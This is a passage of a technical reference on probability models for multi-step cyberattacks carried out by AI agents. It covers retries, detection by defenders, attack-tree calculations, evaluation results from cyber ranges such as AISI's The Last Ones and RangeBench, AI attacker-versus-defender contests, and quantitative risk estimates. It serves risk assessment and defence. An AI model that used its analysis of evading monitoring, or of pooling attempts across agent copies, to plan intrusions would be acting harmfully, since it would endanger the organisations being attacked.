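| One trial, no retries | 0.125 | 0.365 |
| Three whole-chain restarts | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| Three tries per step | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Shared pool of nine attempts | 0.91 | 0.53 |

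On the mixed networks, the kind of retry makes little difference to the chance of success. An attacker with any of the three kinds almost always succeeds on soft networks and rarely succeeds on hard ones. Multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimates the chance of success in one trial, but overestimates it when the attacker can retry each step. The large advantage of step-level retries in the first column therefore depends on failures being mostly due to luck.

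Conditional probabilities for single attempts don't solve this problem by themselves. Applying the repeated-trial formula to 0.5, 0.82 and 0.89, with three tries each, gives 0.87 for the whole attack, far above the true 0.51. The analyst needs the probability of completing each step within three tries, given that the attacker completed each earlier step within three tries. These probabilities are 0.635, 0.844 and 0.949, which multiply to 0.51.

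The same mixture of easy and hard cases complicates research on long tasks. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents succeed less often on longer tasks because each task is a series of steps, and failing any step could end the attempt. If the risk of failure is constant, this is the product rule with equal steps. It predicts that an agent that succeeds on 50% of tasks of a given length will succeed on 80% of tasks about a third as long. Later analyses, including one by Ord, concluded that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on.

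*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve of success rates against task length can't establish this, because a mix of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve. In the example, the success rate among surviving attacks rises from 0.5 to 0.82 and then 0.89, even though the steps on any one network are equally difficult.

Repeated runs provide the missing information. If the risk is constant within each task, the probability that two runs each complete three steps equals the probability that one run completes six. For the mixed networks, both probabilities are 0.27. If the risk fell during an attack, one run of six steps would be more likely to succeed than two separate runs of three. Zhao applied a version of this test to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the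 results were evidence against a falling risk, but in another release they depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times. The test assumes that a long task behaves like a continuation of a shorter one, which these data can't confirm.

### The Last Ones, an attack in 32 steps

AISI's range The Last Ones tests a much longer chain. It simulates an attack on a company network with about 20 hosts, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, each full run had a limit of 100 million tokens across all steps, and the agent could spend more of them on difficult steps.

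Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps per run. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the success rate of 6 in 10 mentioned earlier, which is for a later version of Mythos Preview.

A simple model can show what the average of 22 steps adds to the completion rate. If all 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a 30% chance of finishing would require a success rate of about 0.963 per step, because 0.963^32 is 0.30. The average number of completed steps would then be

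0.963 + 0.963² + … + 0.963^32,

or about 18. The seven unfinished runs would average about 12 steps, whereas the reported figures imply nearly 18. This could mean that Mythos Preview passed the early steps easily and had trouble with a few later ones.

Ten runs are too few to establish this. Under the equal-step model, the number of completed steps varies so much that the average of ten runs has a standard error of 3.7. The observed average is only about one standard error above 18, so chance could easily explain the difference. The completion rate is just as uncertain as in the earlier example of three successes in ten runs. A record of where each run stopped would be more informative than the average, because several failures at the same step would point to a specific obstacle.

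The rise from 3 to 6 completed runs is weak evidence of improvement for the same reason. If both versions had the same true success rate and finished nine of the 20 runs between them, a gap at least this large would occur about 37% of the time. But AISI had other evidence of improvement, because the later version sometimes completed a second range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier version had never finished. In the equal-step model, doubling the completion rate from 0.3 to 0.6 takes only a modest drop in the failure rate at each step, from 3.7% to 1.6%.

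Those step failure rates already include the agent's retries within a run. An analyst who assumed another independent try at every step would raise the estimated chance of finishing from 0.30 to about 0.96, but nothing in the tests supports that assumption. An agent that has used millions of tokens on a step may have little chance of completing it on another try. AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The progress record couldn't show whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan. A retry from the same position might help if the agent had lost track of its plan, but probably not if it lacked the necessary skill.

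A larger token pool might help some models more than others. In their separate analysis of five models on The Last Ones, McFadyen and colleagues found that three were still making progress as they approached 100 million tokens. The other two had nearly levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 probably because it had reached the limit of its ability, and the later version of Mythos Preview after completing most of the steps. If a model always finishes a range, as Help Net Security reports two newer models did on Zero Energy, the results can't show which steps are most likely to stop it.

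### Three hops in the same run

RangeBench offers a larger sample of shorter attacks. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, used AI agents to build 1,148 simulated networks from known software vulnerabilities. Each network has three vulnerable machines in successive layers. The attacker has to compromise them in order, and each compromise counts as one hop. The researchers measured one-, two- and three-hop success within the same runs, so the results directly provide conditional step probabilities.

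Each model made one run per network in each condition, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. The table shows the results when the agents were told which services to target and which public vulnerabilities those services had. The last column shows the result an analyst would get by using the first-hop rate for all three hops.

| Model | First hop | All three hops | All three, given the first | First-hop rate cubed |
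|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% | 40.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% | 24.8% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% | 8.7% |

Kimi K3 completed the first hop in 73.8% of runs and the first two in 64.2%. Its success rate was 87% at both the second and third hops among runs that reached them. Jiang and colleagues emphasise that between a quarter and almost half of the runs that gained a first foothold failed later. Even so, for every model, cubing the first-hop rate greatly underestimates the probability of completing the whole attack.

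This doesn't prove that success at one hop depends on success at another. The first hop may have been harder, or the runs that passed it may have been on networks that were easier throughout. One run per network can't separate these explanations. Jiang and colleagues also collected two runs on each network for Kimi K3, which could show how consistently the same networks stop the agent.

The conditional rates also apply only to similar networks and budgets. An agent that uses most of its 300 turns on the first machine has few left for the others. Kimi K3 completed all three hops 60.8% of the time on networks with about seven visible machines and 50.2% of the time on those with about 50, while its median number of tool calls rose from 104 to 177. When given only the entry address and objective, it completed 15.4% of attacks. Jiang and colleagues also kept only networks where an agent with detailed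 instructions had completed the attack, so the benchmark leaves out networks that may have had no workable path.

While building the networks, they also tested retries that kept the agent's existing context. They gave an agent another 100 turns on 77 attacks that had failed during execution, and it completed 14. When a separate agent first diagnosed what had gone wrong, retries completed 31 of the 77.

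## How the risk of detection limits repeated attempts

The retries considered so far take only time and computation, but retrying on a monitored network also risks detection. An attempt can succeed, fail unnoticed so that the attacker can try again, or fail and alert a defender, who then shuts the attacker out.

If d is the probability that a failed attempt ends the attack, these outcomes have probabilities p, (1 − p)(1 − d) and (1 − p)d. Let S be the attacker's chance of eventually completing the step with no limit on retries. After an unnoticed failure the attacker is in the same position as before, so

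S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S,

which gives

S = p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.1 and d = 0.05, S is 0.69. The repeated-trial formula would approach 1 as attempts increase, but here the alarm comes before the first success 31% of the time. In an attack with five such steps, an alarm at any step ends the whole attack, so the attacker's chance of success is 0.69^5, or 0.16.

When p and d are both small, S is close to p/(p + d) and depends mainly on their ratio. An agent that succeeds on 1% of attempts and faces a 0.5% risk of detection per attempt has a ceiling of 0.67, almost the same as that of an agent with both rates ten times as high.

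### Detection with a limited number of attempts

An attacker makes a second attempt only if the first failed unnoticed, which has probability r = (1 − p)(1 − d). A third attempt needs two unnoticed failures, with probability r², and so on. The chance of success within k attempts is therefore

p(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k − 1)) = p(1 − r^k)/(1 − r).

The table shows the result for a step with p = 0.1.

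| Attempts allowed | No detection | d = 0.05 | d = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.69 | 0.36 |

A 5% risk of detection per attempt hardly matters over three attempts, but over 30 it cuts the attacker's chance of success by more than a quarter. At that risk, the attacker makes only about seven attempts on average before succeeding or being detected, so allowing more attempts soon stops helping.

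Suppose the attacker in the example enters by route A1 and d is 0.2 at every step. With unlimited retries, the chances of completing the three steps are 0.68, 0.77 and 0.83, and the whole attack succeeds with probability 0.44, compared with 1 if there were no detection. With at most three tries per step, detection lowers the attack's probability of success from 0.45 to 0.30.

These figures assume that the attacker keeps all progress. If every failure forces the attacker to restart the whole chain, each unsuccessful trial contains exactly one failed attempt and so one chance of detection. A trial succeeds with probability 0.06, and the ceiling becomes 0.06/(0.06 + 0.94 × 0.2) = 0.24.

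Successful attempts can also set off alarms. If they do so with the same probability d, and the alarm ends the attack before the attacker can use the success, the analyst multiplies the chance of completing each step by 1 − d. The ceiling for the example attack then drops from 0.44 to 0.22. The chance of success for an attacker who makes only one attempt at each step also drops, from 0.06 to 0.03.

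Shared causes of failure lower the ceiling further. If 60% of networks have the weakness that A1 needs, and A1 works half the time on those, unlimited retries at entry succeed with probability 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.50. Treating p as 0.3 on every network would overestimate this probability as 0.68.

A more capable agent is less exposed to detection because it needs fewer attempts. If p doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 while d stays at 0.05, the chance of completing five steps rises from 0.16 to 0.40.

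### Lohn's model of many attackers

Lohn adds detection to the model in which a broken defence stays broken. An attacker has to break n defences and fails n(1 − p)/p times on average while doing so. If each failure goes unnoticed with probability u = 1 − d, Lohn gives the attacker's chance of breaking every defence undetected as

u^(n(1 − p)/p).

With N separate campaigns, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − u^(n(1 − p)/p))^N. A campaign can come from a new attacker or one who returns after the defender removes them.

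Lohn's main example has 15 defences, p = d = 0.05 and 100,000 attackers. The average number of failures is 15 × 19 = 285, and 0.95^285 is about 0.00000045. Across all the attackers, the formula gives a 4.4% chance of a breach, which Lohn reports as less than 5%.

The number of failures varies widely between attackers, and the lucky ones who fail only a few times are the most likely to escape detection. The formula ignores this variation and uses the average number of failures for every attacker. For example, if half of all attackers broke a defence at once and the other half failed 38 times first, the average would be 19 failures. The first group would always escape detection and the second would escape it 14% of the time, so 57% of attackers would get through. With the average of 19 as the exponent, the formula gives 38%.

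Lohn's formula understates the attacker's chance of success because u^K is a convex function of the number of failures K, so Jensen's inequality applies again. The exact chance of getting past one defence is S, which is 0.513 when p = d = 0.05. A single attacker therefore gets past all 15 with probability 0.513^15, or about 0.000045, which is 100 times Lohn's figure. Successful attackers fail about 139 times on average, fewer than half of the 285 failures in the exponent of Lohn's formula.

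With 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 99% if only failed attempts can trigger detection, and 87% if successful attempts can too. Bringing that chance below 5% takes 22 defences in the first case and 21 in the second. These corrected figures were calculated for this reference and don't appear in Lohn's paper.

Lohn also calculates that doubling the number of defences, the average number of attempts needed to break one, or the detection rate would reduce the chance of a breach to about 10^−8. The exact values are much higher, but each change still greatly reduces the chance.

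| Case | Lohn's formula | Exact calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 defences, p = 0.05, d = 0.05 | 4.4% | 99% |
| 30 defences | 0.000002% | 0.02% |
| p = 0.025 | 0.0000009% | 0.9% |
| d = 0.1 | 0.0000009% | 1.2% |

Lohn's claim that a modest number of extra defences can offset an exponential increase in attackers still holds after the correction. Each added defence still multiplies a single attacker's chance of success by a constant, but the constant is 0.51 instead of 0.38. Offsetting a tenfold increase in attackers therefore takes between three and four more defences, instead of between two and three under Lohn's formula.

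The paper makes the same claim for harder defences and better detection, and this doesn't hold when the number of defences is fixed. A single attacker's exact chance of success is

(1 + (1 − p)d/p)^(−n).

A single attacker's chance of success shrinks exponentially as the number of defences, n, grows, but only as a power of d/p. Better detection also has a limit, because the detection probability d can't exceed 1. Still, with 15 defences the power is high enough that doubling d from 0.05 to 0.1 cuts the attacker's chance almost 400-fold.

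Using the average detection rate for every defence understates the attacker's chance of success under the exact calculation, although Lohn describes it as a cautious choice. Suppose two defences have p = 0.05, and the detection rate d is 0 at one and 0.1 at the other. The attacker breaks both with probability 0.34, compared with 0.26 if d is 0.05 at each. The attacker can retry an unmonitored defence without limit, and strong monitoring elsewhere doesn't fully make up for that.

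In another version of the model, Lohn measures delay in time. The defender finds attackers at a constant rate λ, each defence takes time τ to break, and an attacker gets past n defences undetected with probability e^(−λτn). Speeding up both sides equally leaves this probability unchanged, though faster attackers can fit more campaigns into a given period. The formula is exact if every defence takes the same time to break, and the same correction applies if the times vary. With λτ = 1 and a million attacks, the defender needs 21 defences to keep the chance of a breach at or below 0.1% if every break takes time τ, but 30 if the times follow an exponential distribution with mean τ.

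Lohn assumes that attackers don't tell each other which defences they have broken, because defenders might overhear and repair them. An operator running many copies of one agent could pool the copies' results more easily, which would raise the chance of a breach even above the corrected figures.

### Penalties instead of an end to the attack

Some attack-tree models treat detection as a penalty to the attacker. *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, by Jürgenson and Willemson, gives each step a cost, a success probability and two expected penalties, one if the step succeeds and one if it fails. The attacker chooses the set of steps with the highest expected profit, which is the value of the goal times the chance of reaching it, minus the expected costs and penalties.

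In their example, the attacker needs step C and either A or B to reach a goal worth 10,000. Each step succeeds with probability 0.8, costs 100 and carries an expected penalty of 1,000 whether or not it succeeds. An attacker who tries only A and C succeeds with probability 0.64 and expects a profit of 4,200. Adding B as a backup raises the probability to 0.768 and the expected profit to 4,380.

If the penalty were 1,200, the backup would no longer be worthwhile and the attacker's chance of success would fall back to 0.64. A penalty can therefore change the value at the root even though every leaf keeps the same success probability.

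That model has the attacker carry out all the chosen steps simultaneously, so they pay for B even when A works. Jürgenson and Willemson's *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations* instead has the attacker take the steps in a fixed order and skip any that can no longer affect the outcome, so the attack stops once the outcome is settled. Skipping steps saves their expenses, so the expected profit is never lower than in the simultaneous model, and it is higher if every step has a positive expense.

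In the same example, an attacker who tries A, then B if A fails, and then C if either worked expects a profit of 5,304. Starting with C raises the expected profit to 5,524, because the attacker can skip A and B if C fails. The attacker then needs the backup, B, only 16% of the time, and trying it is worthwhile unless its cost and penalty together exceed 8,000. For an attacker who has to commit to every step in advance, the limit is 1,280. Penalties therefore deter an AI agent much less if it can wait for each result before deciding whether to try again.

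The serial attacker stops only when further steps can't change the result. Jürgenson and Willemson considered a fully adaptive attacker, who can choose any next step or give up at any time, too complicated to analyse with the methods they had. Retries at one step are simple to analyse, though. If p and the expected expense stay the same, an attacker who finds the first attempt worthwhile should keep trying until one works. But if failures suggest that the target lacks the necessary weakness, the attacker should eventually stop.

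Suppose that entry by A1 is worth 1,000 and each attempt costs 150, including the expected penalty. In the case where 60% of networks have the weakness, the next attempt has an expected value before costs of 300 at first, 214 after one failure and 136 after two. The attacker stops after two failures because a third attempt would cost more than its expected value. The total chance of success is therefore 0.45, instead of the 0.60 that unlimited retries would approach.

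Jürgenson and Willemson prove that the order of the steps affects the attacker's profit but not the chance of success. This holds because a caught attacker pays the penalty and carries on. If an alarm ends the attack, order can also affect the chance of success. With one try at each entry route and d = 0.2, the attacker's chance of getting in is 0.412 starting with A1 and 0.392 starting with A2. Without detection, the chance is 0.44 in either order.

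Noisy-OR can greatly overestimate the chance of success when one alarm closes both routes. With unlimited retries, the ceilings for A1 and A2 are 0.68 and 0.56, which noisy-OR combines into 0.86. But an attacker can't keep trying A1 until the alarm goes off and then start afresh on A2, because the alarm closes A2 as well. If all attempts are independent, the best plan is to keep trying A1, and the correct value for the OR node is 0.68, the same as the maximum rule gives.

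### Lockouts and shared alarms

A lockout is a form of detection that follows a fixed rule. If an account locks permanently after five failures and p is 0.1, the repeated-trial formula gives a 0.41 chance of success. A random alarm with d = 0.2 also stops the attacker after five failures on average if no attempt succeeds, but it gives a lower chance, 0.36. An analyst who replaces a fixed limit with a detection rate with the same average will therefore get a different result.

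Lohn lists account lockouts, limits on data transfers, and human approval for risky actions as ways defenders can slow an attack. A temporary lockout belongs in the time-based model because it limits the number of attempts per hour but not the total. A lockout of a single account may also leave the rest of the attack unaffected, in which case it limits attempts at one leaf without ending the campaign.

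When several agents attack the same network, they usually face the same alarms. Suppose ten copies of an agent work on one step with p = 0.1 and d = 0.05. Treating them as ten separate campaigns, each with a ceiling of 0.69, gives a chance above 0.999 that at least one succeeds. But if an alarm caused by any copy shuts out all of them and the copies take turns, their combined ceiling is still 0.69.

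The defender's speed matters when attempts overlap. Ten attempts in sequence have a 0.55 probability of at least one success if the defender responds to each alarm immediately. If all ten finish before the defender can respond, the probability is 0.65, the same as without detection. Analysts therefore need to know how quickly the defender responds, as well as how often an attempt triggers an alarm.

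### Attacks on many separate targets

An alarm at one organisation doesn't normally stop attempts at another. If the five-step attack with a ceiling of 0.16 is run independently against ten organisations, the chance of at least one success is 0.82. Detection therefore protects a particular organisation much more than it protects a large group in which the attacker will accept any victim. An analyst has to decide whether the root of the tree represents success against a particular organisation or against any member of a group.

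The ten results won't be independent if the agent lacks a skill that every attack needs, or if the organisations use the same monitoring product. Defenders may also warn each other, so an alarm at the first organisation could raise d at the rest.

Detection rates also differ between networks, and averaging them can obscure how easy the unmonitored ones are to attack. Suppose that half of networks have no monitoring and the other half have d = 0.1, with p = 0.1 at each of five steps. With unlimited retries, the attack always succeeds on the unmonitored networks and succeeds 4% of the time on the monitored ones, for an overall success rate of 52%. Using the average d of 0.05 for every network gives only 16%.

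### What tests without a security team can show

Agents on AISI's early ranges faced no penalty for triggering alerts, and Zero Energy had automated endpoint protection but no security team. These tests therefore provide little information about d. In April 2026, AISI announced plans for ranges with active monitoring, endpoint detection and real-time incident response.

The two Astra models succeeded in all 23 completed runs on Zero Energy, so the endpoint protection ended none of them. With 95% confidence, its chance of ending such a run is below about 12%. This limit applies to a full run on that one range, so it can't serve as d for a single action or step. It also leaves out the effect of people watching the alerts.

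Mathur quotes AISI's warning that a real attacker would have to "avoid or outpace" any security team monitoring and responding. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre said that such attacks would be detectable, but that detection helps only if defenders react in time.

The length of the runs suggests how much a security team might change the results. Suppose a team had a constant 5% chance per hour of finding and removing the agent. A run of 15.4 hours, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra, would finish undetected 45% of the time, compared with 11% for a run of 42.6 hours, the median for GPT-6 Astra. The 5% is invented, but the example shows how two models with the same perfect record could have very different success rates on a monitored network.

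Irregular tests evasion as a separate skill. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on the evasion challenges, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from Sol's 85%. A higher p may therefore not come with a lower d. Astra's 48% failure rate on the evasion challenges doesn't measure the chance that an attempt on a real network alerts someone who ends the attack, so an analyst can't use it as a detection probability.

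### Alerts that change from one run to the next

An alert contributes to d only if it leads to a response that stops the attacker. If half of failed attempts trigger an alert and the defender acts in time on one alert in ten, d is 0.05. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) cites a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day, of which only 0.01%, or about 2 to 13 a day, related to real attacks.

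Prinos and Brush work for Horizon3.ai, which sells an automated attack tool. They ran the tool against an eight-machine laboratory network protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial security product. In early trials, alerts left over from one run made Defender treat the machines as high-risk. It then isolated machines and restricted accounts so quickly that several later runs produced almost no results. The researchers had to clear the old alerts between runs.

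On a real network, an attacker can't count on such a reset, so d may rise with each failure. If p is 0.1 and d starts at 0.05 and rises by 0.05 after each failure, the ceiling is 0.41 instead of 0.69. This effect would not show up in runs that begin with no alerts.

The product's behaviour also changed without any change to its settings. In two baseline runs two days apart, it recorded 111 and 991 events in which it restricted a compromised account. This ninefold increase shows that a detection rate measured on one day may not hold on another. It doesn't mean that d rose ninefold, because the events aren't separate attacks.

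Counting alerts can also give the wrong value for d. One rule against the theft of login credentials fired 55 times while the attack tool made 370 attempts to steal them. The researchers found that the rule had fired on ordinary Windows activity, so dividing the two numbers would wrongly suggest that it caught 15% of attempts. The product reports some repeated events only once an hour, so it may also have blocked attempts that the records don't show. To estimate d, testers have to match each alert to an attempt and check whether the product stopped the attack.

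### Tests with AI defenders

Two studies from 2026 used AI agents to attack and defend simulated networks. Both have authors from Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software and one of the defending models, and from CYBER RANGES, which supplied some or all of the networks. The companies have a commercial interest in such tests, and the results are for their own systems.

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez et al., 2026) compared attacks on the same networks with and without an AI defender. On networks of 6 and 30 machines, the attacker captured every flag without the defender and none against the most effective of three defensive strategies. In a military scenario, the number of compromised machines fell from 16 to 0. On a company network, the attacker progressed at a third of the speed and compromised 45% fewer machines.

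The defenders hardened the networks as well as watching for intrusions, and on the two flag-based networks they finished the first round of hardening within 15 minutes. The comparison therefore combines a lower p with a higher d. A third set of runs, on hardened networks with no defender present during the attack, would help to separate the two effects.

Faster detection didn't always help the defender. When defending the company network, a small model called alias2-mini detected the attacker ten times sooner than Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did. But it failed to replace exposed passwords and locked itself out of systems. The attacker compromised 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

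In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) ran 20 more contests on the company and military networks. Opus 4.6 was always the attacker. The defender, either Opus 4.6 or alias2-mini, had a 30-minute head start. The researchers classified all ten company-network runs as compromises and all ten military-network runs as successful defences or stalemates.

The stronger defender limited the damage without changing that classification. On the company network, the attacker compromised an average of 4.6 machines against Opus 4.6 and 9.8 against alias2-mini. However, the distinction between success and failure was not entirely consistent. Two runs each ended with two compromised machines, but the researchers counted one as a compromise and the other as a marginal defence because in that run the attacker broke through after the defender's session had ended.

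Detection was neither sufficient nor necessary to stop an attack. In one run on the company network, the defender noticed the attacker within 21 minutes but still lost four machines. In a run on the military network, the attacker made more than 80,000 login guesses and the defender never noticed, yet the attack failed because the network's internal barriers held. If each guess had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, at least one would almost certainly have worked.

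The military results may also be partly due to the time limit. In earlier tests without a defender, an AI attacker needed about 48 hours in total to compromise the military network fully, compared with 4 hours for the company network. The contests gave the attacker about five and a half hours. Balassone and colleagues argue that more time would not have changed the results, because the attackers had run out of workable approaches and were repeating scans. Runs of the same length with no defender would test whether the time limit mattered.

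Across the 20 runs, the time from the attacker's first action to detection ranged from 8 minutes to more than 2 hours, and in three runs the defender never detected the attacker. An analyst can't convert these times into d without knowing how many attempts the attacker made before each detection. The times fit a time-based model better, but that model also needs the time from detection to removal, and in some runs the defender never removed the attacker.

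## How published AI cyber risk assessments count attempts

Estimating the total damage from AI-assisted attacks requires the number of attempts as well as the success rate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimated this damage for nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by amateurs to espionage by states. SaferAI, a group that works on AI risk management, led the project.

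Each of their nine models multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. Their published example covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies by criminal groups of about ten people. Without AI, they assume 10 groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a success probability of 0.064 and damage of about $0.8 million per success:

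10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million = $102 million per year.

Nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how AI would change each factor in the ransomware example, and language models playing the part of experts did the same for all nine scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact results for decisions, but their method shows where assumptions about retries can enter the estimates.

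### Combining techniques and tactics

The models follow MITRE ATT&CK, which groups attackers' techniques under 14 tactics, such as gaining initial access. An attack succeeds only if every tactic in the model succeeds. When Murray and colleagues split a tactic into techniques, they use one of three operators. AND and OR work as in an attack tree, with OR calculated by noisy-OR. With CHOICE, unlike OR, the attacker can try only one technique, and the tactic succeeds if that technique does.

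*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives equations for AND and OR but no formula for CHOICE, which it describes in words. Its example is an attacker who can send stolen data out over the network or have an insider remove it, but who would risk exposure by trying both.

To calculate CHOICE, an analyst needs the probability wᵢ that the attacker picks technique i, and the probability pᵢ that it then succeeds. The value is

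w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

An analyst who doesn't know how the attacker chooses between the two entry routes in the example attack can still give a range of 0.2 to 0.3, as long as the choice doesn't depend on information about the particular network.

CHOICE limits the number of techniques but not the number of attempts. An attacker who picks A1 and makes three independent attempts succeeds with probability 0.657, higher than the 0.44 that OR gives for one attempt at each route. If the risk of exposure rules out a second technique, it may also rule out retrying the first, but the analyst has to specify this.

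Murray and colleagues combine tactics by multiplying conditional probabilities. In the ransomware example, the most likely values for the nine uncertain tactics range from 0.5 to 0.9, and their product is 0.064. Experts estimate each tactic's probability given that the attacker completed the previous one. Murray and colleagues treat this as equivalent to conditioning on all the earlier tactics, which is correct if no tactic can succeed until all the earlier ones have. But it can be wrong if an expert considers each pair of tactics separately. For the earlier mix of soft and hard networks, that would give 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82 = 0.34 instead of 0.365.

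### One probability for every use of a tactic

An attacker may use the same tactic several times, for example to move from one machine to the next, and a method that has worked once is more likely to work again. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts for one joint probability that covers every use of a tactic during the attack. This reduces the number of questions, but they acknowledge that it makes each one harder. The expert has to guess how often the attacker will use the tactic and how each success affects the next attempt.

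The joint probability isn't enough to calculate the effect of retries. The baseline probability for movement between machines is 0.65. If that covers three independent uses, each succeeds with probability 0.866, and a second attempt at each would raise the joint probability to 0.95. If a method that works once always works again, only the first use is uncertain, and a second attempt at it would raise the joint probability to 0.88.

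These figures already include some retries. Murray and colleagues mention, in explaining the 0.5 for running malicious code, that an attacker whose first technique fails could try another. An analyst who applied the repeated-trial formula to 0.5 might count those retries twice.

The figures also account for detection. The ransomware model has no separate tactic for evading defences because Murray and colleagues expect experts to allow for evasion in the other tactics. A failure may therefore mean that the defender has expelled the attacker. If half of all failures in moving between machines ended the attack, an attacker allowed up to three attempts would succeed with probability 0.78, whereas the repeated-trial formula gives 0.96.

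### The number of attempts per year

In the ransomware example, an attempt means launching an exploit against a particular internet-facing application or device, so scanning for targets doesn't count. Other sources seem to use much broader definitions. Murray and colleagues cite 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022, which they calculate would mean about 160,000 attempts a year for each person involved, with only a handful of successes. They suspect that some published statistics count every phishing email or scan.

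The assessment found no direct data on how many exploits a group launches, so it uses 200, chosen after comparing three rough estimates. The lowest, 150, is based on the working hours available to a group of ten. The middle estimate, 350, is about 35 successful attacks per group per year divided by a success probability of about 10%. The highest, 400, is the number of ransoms a group might need to stay motivated, divided by the chances of success and payment.

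Two of the three estimates thus depend on the success probability. If retries double that probability, half as many attempts would explain the same 35 successes. An analyst who raises the success probability without lowering the number of attempts will predict more successes than the historical record supports.

The limit on working hours would matter much less to AI agents. Yet the simulated experts raised the most likely number of attempts only from 200 to about 215 for the best AI of late 2025, and to about 250 for AI that could solve every benchmark task. In their explanations, they mentioned the risk of detection and the need for more infrastructure. Their estimates for quantities of this kind were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%. The evidence is therefore weak for the finding that attempts per attacker were never the largest cause of a change in risk.

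### Counting the same retries twice

Suppose an AI agent can make three independent tries at initial access, which has a baseline probability of 0.6. The table shows how the ransomware estimate changes depending on where an analyst counts these tries.

| Where the analyst counts the three tries | Attempts per group | Success probability | Successes per group | Total damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
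| Nowhere | 200 | 0.064 | 13 | $102 million |
| In the probability of initial access | 200 | 0.100 | 20 | $160 million |
| In the attempts per year | 600 | 0.064 | 38 | $307 million |
| In both | 600 | 0.100 | 60 | $479 million |

The $160 million estimate is right if the agent retries only initial access, against the same target, while the $307 million estimate is right if each try is a complete attack on a different target. Counting the tries in both places gives the agent up to 1,800 tries at initial access, three times as many as it really has.

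The original $102 million may also be right. It needs no adjustment for retries if the expert who gave the figure of 0.6 already had three tries in mind, or if initial access fails only on networks where the exploit can never work.

### Retries in the benchmark results

The models use test results from two benchmarks. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench uses real software vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to report them. Experts estimated each risk factor for an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty. Murray and colleagues define an AI's level as the hardest task it can complete in a single-sample test, and their methodology paper specifies success more than nine times out of ten.

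A model that solves a task in one run out of five therefore counts as unable to solve it, although it would have an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent runs. The indicator leaves out retries, so they affect the risk estimate only if the experts account for them elsewhere.

The available BountyBench results, though, were for pass@3. A model with a success rate of only 0.54 per run has a 90% chance of solving a task at least once in three runs. Murray and colleagues say that using pass@3 slightly overestimates the AI's ability, but it could move the result by a whole level.

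They ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest. The best model had solved those ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. They then found the largest n for which 1 + 2 + … + n doesn't exceed 113, which is 14. The simulated experts had provided estimates for the task ranked 14th. If the model had missed any one of its three hardest tasks on a single attempt, n would have been 11 or 12, and the next task down with estimates was ranked 3rd.

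Murray and colleagues published enough detail for others to check this procedure. Their human experts hadn't considered the 14th task, so the researchers used another task, which is ranked 13th in their text but 16th in their table. If the table is right, that task would be too hard to qualify, and the rule would again select the task ranked 3rd.

An average success rate doesn't show how much retries would help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a success rate of about 50% on Cybench's medium tasks. One method for converting such scores assumes that the model always solves the easier half and never the harder half. If the model instead solved each medium task half the time, ten independent attempts would almost certainly be enough to solve any given one.

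### Expected successes and the chance of at least one

The first three factors in the ransomware example give an expected 128 successes per year across all groups. This is the right quantity for adding up losses, but it doesn't give the chance that a particular organisation suffers a breach.

If attackers make 50 attempts, each with a 0.04 probability of success, the expected number of successes is 50 × 0.04 = 2, whether or not the attempts are independent. If each attempt targets a different organisation and every success causes the same loss, the expected total loss is twice that amount.

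If all 50 attempts target one organisation and are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96^50 = 0.87. The expected number of successes is still 2, but a second success may do little further damage if the attacker already has the data. The expected damage is then about 0.87 times the loss from one breach, and multiplying that loss by 2 instead would more than double the estimate.

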